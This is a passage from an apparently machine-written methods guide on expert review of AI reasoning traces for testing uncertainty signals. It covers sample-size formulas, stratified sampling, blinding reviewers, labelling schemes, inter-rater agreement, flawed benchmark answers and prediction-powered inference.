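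$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The constants give the review an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one when none exists.

| Error rates to tell apart | Traces per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 59 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 |
| 5% and 10% | 431 |

About 60 traces per group are therefore enough to detect a strong signal, while a weak one could take a specialist months of reading.

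Both formulas assume that the traces are independent, but traces that answer the same question are likely to share mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, then 60 traces, three on each of 20 questions, provide about as much information as 30 independent ones, and the limit after a perfect result rises from 5% to nearly 10%. It is therefore better to review one trace from each of 60 questions. Yeadon and colleagues had three physics solutions per question, so they treated each question and its solutions as a single unit when they calculated margins of error.

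### Why read the low-uncertainty traces?

If experts review only the outputs that a signal marks as highly uncertain, they can miss many of the errors, even when the signal works well. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs. The signal marks 800 as low in uncertainty, of which 5% are wrong, and 200 as high, of which 40% are wrong. The low group then contains 40 errors and the high group 80, so the experts would miss a third of the errors.

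Reviewers need to sample from both groups to see this. If they read 60 outputs from each, they should find about 3 errors in the low group and 24 in the high group. The raw total of 27 errors in 120 outputs suggests an error rate of 22.5%, which is far too high because the sample contains too many high-uncertainty outputs. To correct this, they weight each group's error rate $\hat p_g$ by its share $W_g$ of all outputs:

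$$\hat p = \sum_g W_g\,\hat p_g = 0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.12$$

The standard error is about 2.6 percentage points. But the review provides only a rough estimate of how many errors the signal misses. Three errors in 60 outputs are compatible with a true error rate between 1% and 14%. If the high group's rate is exactly 40%, the low group could contain between 9% and 58% of all errors. Reviewing 300 low-uncertainty outputs, with the same 5% error rate, would narrow that range to about 22–45%. A laboratory that wants to leave low-uncertainty outputs unchecked should therefore draw most of its review sample from that group, although most of those outputs will be correct.

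Expert review should compare at least two groups of answers with different levels of uncertainty. Because CoCoA scores are continuous, dividing them into five bands would show whether errors increase steadily with uncertainty or only at the highest scores. The sample should also cover each type of answer separately. In the gene predictions, uncertainty differed so much between "unchanged" and the other answers that filtering them all together lowered accuracy. A sample divided only by uncertainty would not show whether errors varied with uncertainty or with the type of answer.

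### What should reviewers see?

Reviewers should not see the uncertainty score, because someone who expects a mistake may look harder for one. There is more direct evidence for hiding the reference answer, though it comes from language models reviewing traces, not from human reviewers. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the 237 physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. Among solutions with a wrong answer, seeing the correct one raised the share of flawed solutions the models caught by 30 percentage points. Among solutions that reached the right answer but contained an error, the share changed by −8 points (95% interval −20 to +3). The models were mostly comparing final answers, which did not help them find errors when the answers matched.

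The researchers then gave seven of the models a false reference answer and left the solutions unchanged. When the false reference matched a solution's wrong conclusion, the rate at which models flagged the solution was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. Without a reference, models had identified the exact faulty step in 177 cases. In 98 of those cases, the same model judged the solution free of errors when given the false reference. When the false reference conflicted with a sound solution, the flag rate rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags pointed to a step in the reasoning instead of the conclusion.

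People may be prone to something similar. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 paid online participants a model's reasoning about a moral scenario with an image. Each person saw one explanation, and most explanations contained a planted flaw. The participants reported an error at these rates:

| Planted flaw | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
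| Missing premise or step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People who agreed more with the model's verdict were less likely to report an error (a correlation of −0.29) and much more likely to trust the model (0.82). Park and colleagues suggest that agreement reduces scrutiny, but they asked about errors before agreement, so noticing a flaw may have reduced agreement. The effect of tone is clearer because they assigned tone at random. Words such as "definitely" and "clearly" lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 40%. A fluent, certain explanation might mislead a reviewer of scientific traces in the same way.

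The low detection rate for missing steps matters most for a test of soundness, because a trace can contain only true statements and still give no reason for its conclusion. Specialists reading about their own subject may do much better than these participants, but a review should measure how many flaws they catch. If reviewers catch only 39% of flaws, finding none in 60 traces is consistent with a true flaw rate as high as 12%, compared with 5% if they caught every flaw. False alarms also make it harder to compare groups. With the table's rates for contradictions, telling a 10% flaw rate from a 30% one would take about 260 traces per group instead of 60.

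Planting known errors in the material under review measures how well a reviewer detects them. For *ENGTRACE*, a set of engineering problems that a program generates from templates, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) mixed four defective templates into the 30 that each expert reviewed for their branch of engineering. All 15 experts rejected every defective template they saw. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) recommends pairs of cases that differ by a single fact, so that the altered case measures missed errors and the verified one measures false alarms. In a small chemistry trial, ChatGPT found three of five altered facts, then found the other two after the user mentioned that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. It also raised speculative doubts about the verified case. One person who knew the correct answers scored all six conversations, so the trial demonstrates the method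 but doesn't establish how often such errors occur.

Reviewers eventually need outside evidence, and they can see it in a second pass. For *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions about why chemical effects occur, eight chemists answered each of 600 questions before they saw the supporting passage from the source paper. At least five of the eight chose the official answer on 94% of the questions. The same order would suit a review of reasoning traces. Reviewers would first judge the steps, then see the reference answer and record any change separately to preserve the first judgement.

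### What should reviewers label?

An overall rating of soundness is too vague to test an uncertainty signal. In a study of 300 engineering solutions by Gull and colleagues, experts' ratings of overall soundness followed the correctness of the final answer almost perfectly (AUROC 0.974), so they added little to an answer key. The experts were not necessarily careless, since 175 of the 178 incorrect steps they found behind correct answers were calculation slips, which a reasonable reader may not count against the whole argument.

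Reviewers can avoid this by labelling the final answer and the steps separately. Yeadon and colleagues asked only for the first false claim. They did not ask which step did most to cause the final answer, because that requires an additional, less reliable judgement. In the trial round, their annotators disagreed most about how to treat approaches that the model had tried and dropped, so reviewers should agree on a rule for these before they start.

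Reviewers need a third label to show whether the false step supports the conclusion. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps how the steps of a trace depend on one another and found that models do not use most of their erroneous steps to derive the final answer. In a manual check of apparently unused errors, a connection missing from the map explained only 10% of them. The CD3EAP mistake is different because the whole argument depends on it. If reviewers record only that a trace contains an error, they will score an uncertainty signal the same for detecting a corrected slip as for detecting a false premise.

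Extra labels can add little information. Yeadon and colleagues also tried a coherence rating and a list of error types. They dropped both the rating and the list because annotators gave the same coherence rating 92% of the time and two of the error types accounted for 75% of the judgements. A trial on about 20 traces would reveal such problems before experts review the full sample.

### How far do experts agree?

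In that trial round, six annotators independently read 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed on:

- whether the final answer was correct, 93.0% of the time
- whether the solution contained an error, 85.9% of the time
- exactly which step was the first error, 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if neighbouring steps count as a match

A review can therefore use the presence of an error as its main result, but it needs a way to settle disagreements about which step is faulty before it can test whether uncertainty rises there. The full study also had such disagreements. When the physicists and the debating language models both named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance. The lead author settled the disputes without seeing which side had proposed each label. These decisions determined 16 of the labels for the 24 solutions that had a correct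 answer but contained an error, so the evidence about unsound reasoning behind correct answers depends heavily on one person's judgement.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If two reviewers each call 95% of traces sound at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa, its extension to more than two reviewers, subtract the agreement expected by chance:

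$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the trial solutions contained errors as often as the full set did (107 of 237), 85.9% agreement on whether a solution contained an error corresponds to a kappa of about 0.72.

When nearly everything gets the same label, a few disagreements can make kappa very low. Gull and colleagues' experts approved almost all the problem templates, and their agreement on approval had a kappa of 0.589. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by common labels, was 0.914 for the same votes. Chen and colleagues chose a measure related to AC1 for this reason. Most traces in a low-uncertainty group will usually be sound, so a review should report the raw agreement and the number of disputed traces along with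 kappa.

Experts can agree closely if the task is specific enough. Gull and colleagues had three experts read each of 137 answers that an automatic check had marked wrong. The experts worked through an ordered list of possible mistakes, from an invented value down to an arithmetic slip, and stopped at the first that applied. Their kappa was 0.912. In the separate study of 300 solutions, experts reached a kappa of 0.781 when labelling every step and 0.966 when labelling the final answer. They had to give a written reason for each step they called incorrect, and they later judged the disputed steps again without seeing whose labels they were judging. It is also easier to agree when labelling every step than when naming the first error, because two readers can agree on nine steps out of ten and still name different first errors.

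Annotators in *CodeTracer* (2026) agreed on the critical error in failed programming runs with a kappa of 0.73, and they could work backwards from a failing test. Annotators in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) judged whether the reasoning in traces was formal or everyday. For models that do not write long reasoning traces, their kappa was only 0.15, rising to 0.19 after a second round of labelling. Because this category depends so much on the annotator's judgement, it is a poor test of an uncertainty signal.

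### When the reference answer is wrong

For seven of the 137 engineering answers, most of the experts chose "no error", meaning that the answer was correct or that the question allowed it. The rate was higher in physics, where Yeadon and colleagues closely checked 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to one about metal fatigue depended on the maximum number of loading cycles. The reference assumed ten million, but one million is equally standard.

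The research company FutureHouse found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later put the error rate at 18%. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

When a reference answer is wrong, the benchmark counts a confident right answer as a failure of the uncertainty signal. In the earlier example, the true error rates were 5% in the low-uncertainty group and 40% in the high-uncertainty group. If 16% of the references were wrong and none of the model's wrong answers matched one, the measured error rates would rise to about 20% and 50%. Right answers would then make up three-quarters of the apparent errors in the low-uncertainty group, but only about a fifth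 in the high-uncertainty group.

After Zhai and colleagues corrected the wording or answers of some exam questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy on those questions rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28 on a scale of 0 to 100. One question asked how often a program should accept words that a language model proposes if the same model also checks them. The original reference answer was less than 100%, because different hardware routines round numbers differently. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, so a model that gave it with full confidence would have been scored as confidently wrong.

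The exam's worked solutions are even less reliable. Among the questions that failed Zhai and colleagues' first check, 70% of those in chemistry and 66% of those in biology and medicine had invalid solutions. Reviewers therefore can't judge a model's steps by comparing them with the official solutions.

A review should examine each apparent confident error before counting it. *AutoVerifier* (2026) reports a manual review of 80 cases where an automatic marker disagreed with a benchmark, sorting them into real errors by the marker, ambiguous references, questions with several valid answers, and probable mistakes in the benchmark. Reviewers can use similar categories to test an uncertainty signal, counting only the model's real errors as confident errors. They should also check a random sample of the answers that the benchmark marked right, because the model and the reference can share a mistake.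 Checking only the apparent errors would bias the result in the signal's favour, because it would correct only the marking mistakes that make the signal look worse.

### Combining a few expert labels with many automatic ones

A language model can read thousands of traces in the time an expert needs for a few, but its judgements may be biased. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines the two sources. An automatic reader labels all $N$ traces, experts label a random sample $S$ of $n$ of them, and the difference between the two on that sample corrects the overall result:

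$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(y_i - m_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the automatic label and $y_i$ is the expert's label, each 1 for a flawed trace and 0 for a sound one. Suppose the automatic reader flags 20% of 2,000 traces. On 100 that the experts also read, it flags 18% and they flag 12%. The corrected estimate is 20 − (18 − 12) = 14%. The correction works even if the automatic reader misses the same kinds of flaws as the model under test, because comparing its labels with the experts' measures the bias.

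How much expert time this saves depends on how well the automatic labels predict the experts' labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for planning a review. Let $n^{*}$ be the number of expert labels that would be needed without any automatic ones, and $R^2$ the squared correlation between the two kinds of label. Solved for $n$, the formula becomes

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{N/n^{*} - 1}{1-R^2}}$$

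With an $R^2$ of 0.70 and 2,000 automatic labels, 65 expert labels are as informative as $n^{*} = 200$ expert labels alone. Adding more automatic labels hardly helps, because the number of expert labels needed, $n$, can't fall below $n^{*}(1-R^2)$, which is 60 here.

An $R^2$ of 0.70 may be optimistic for reasoning traces. Yeadon and colleagues published results for eight models reading without a reference answer, which imply an $R^2$ of about 0.5 for the best, Claude Fable 5, and almost zero for Qwen3-32B. By Kim's formula, a review that would otherwise need 200 expert labels would need about 100 with Claude Fable 5 as the reader and 199 with Qwen3-32B. The saving would probably be smaller for flawed solutions with right answers, which were much harder for the models to detect. Gull and colleagues found the same weakness when they planted 60 misstated rules in otherwise correct engineering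 solutions. Four language models each labelled at most about a third of the misstated rules as errors.

Automatic labels can also vary in quality within a review. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a language model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, depending on what they rated. Experts should then read more of the traces that the automatic reader labels less reliably. Kim's example has 500 traces with an $R^2$ of 0.8 and 500 with an $R^2$ of 0.3. The smallest sample that matches 200 expert labels takes 33 traces from the first set and 61 from the second. The gain over an equal sampling rate is modest, at most about 13% in the cases Kim tested, and planning the sample requires a trial review to estimate each $R^2$.

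Experts should also choose the sample in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods of this kind assume earlier results do not influence which items people label next. Newer versions can allow for this influence. A biologist who finds a mistaken gene name and then looks for more traces about that gene may learn a lot about the model, but the estimated error rate should exclude those extra traces unless the analysis accounts for how the biologist chose them.
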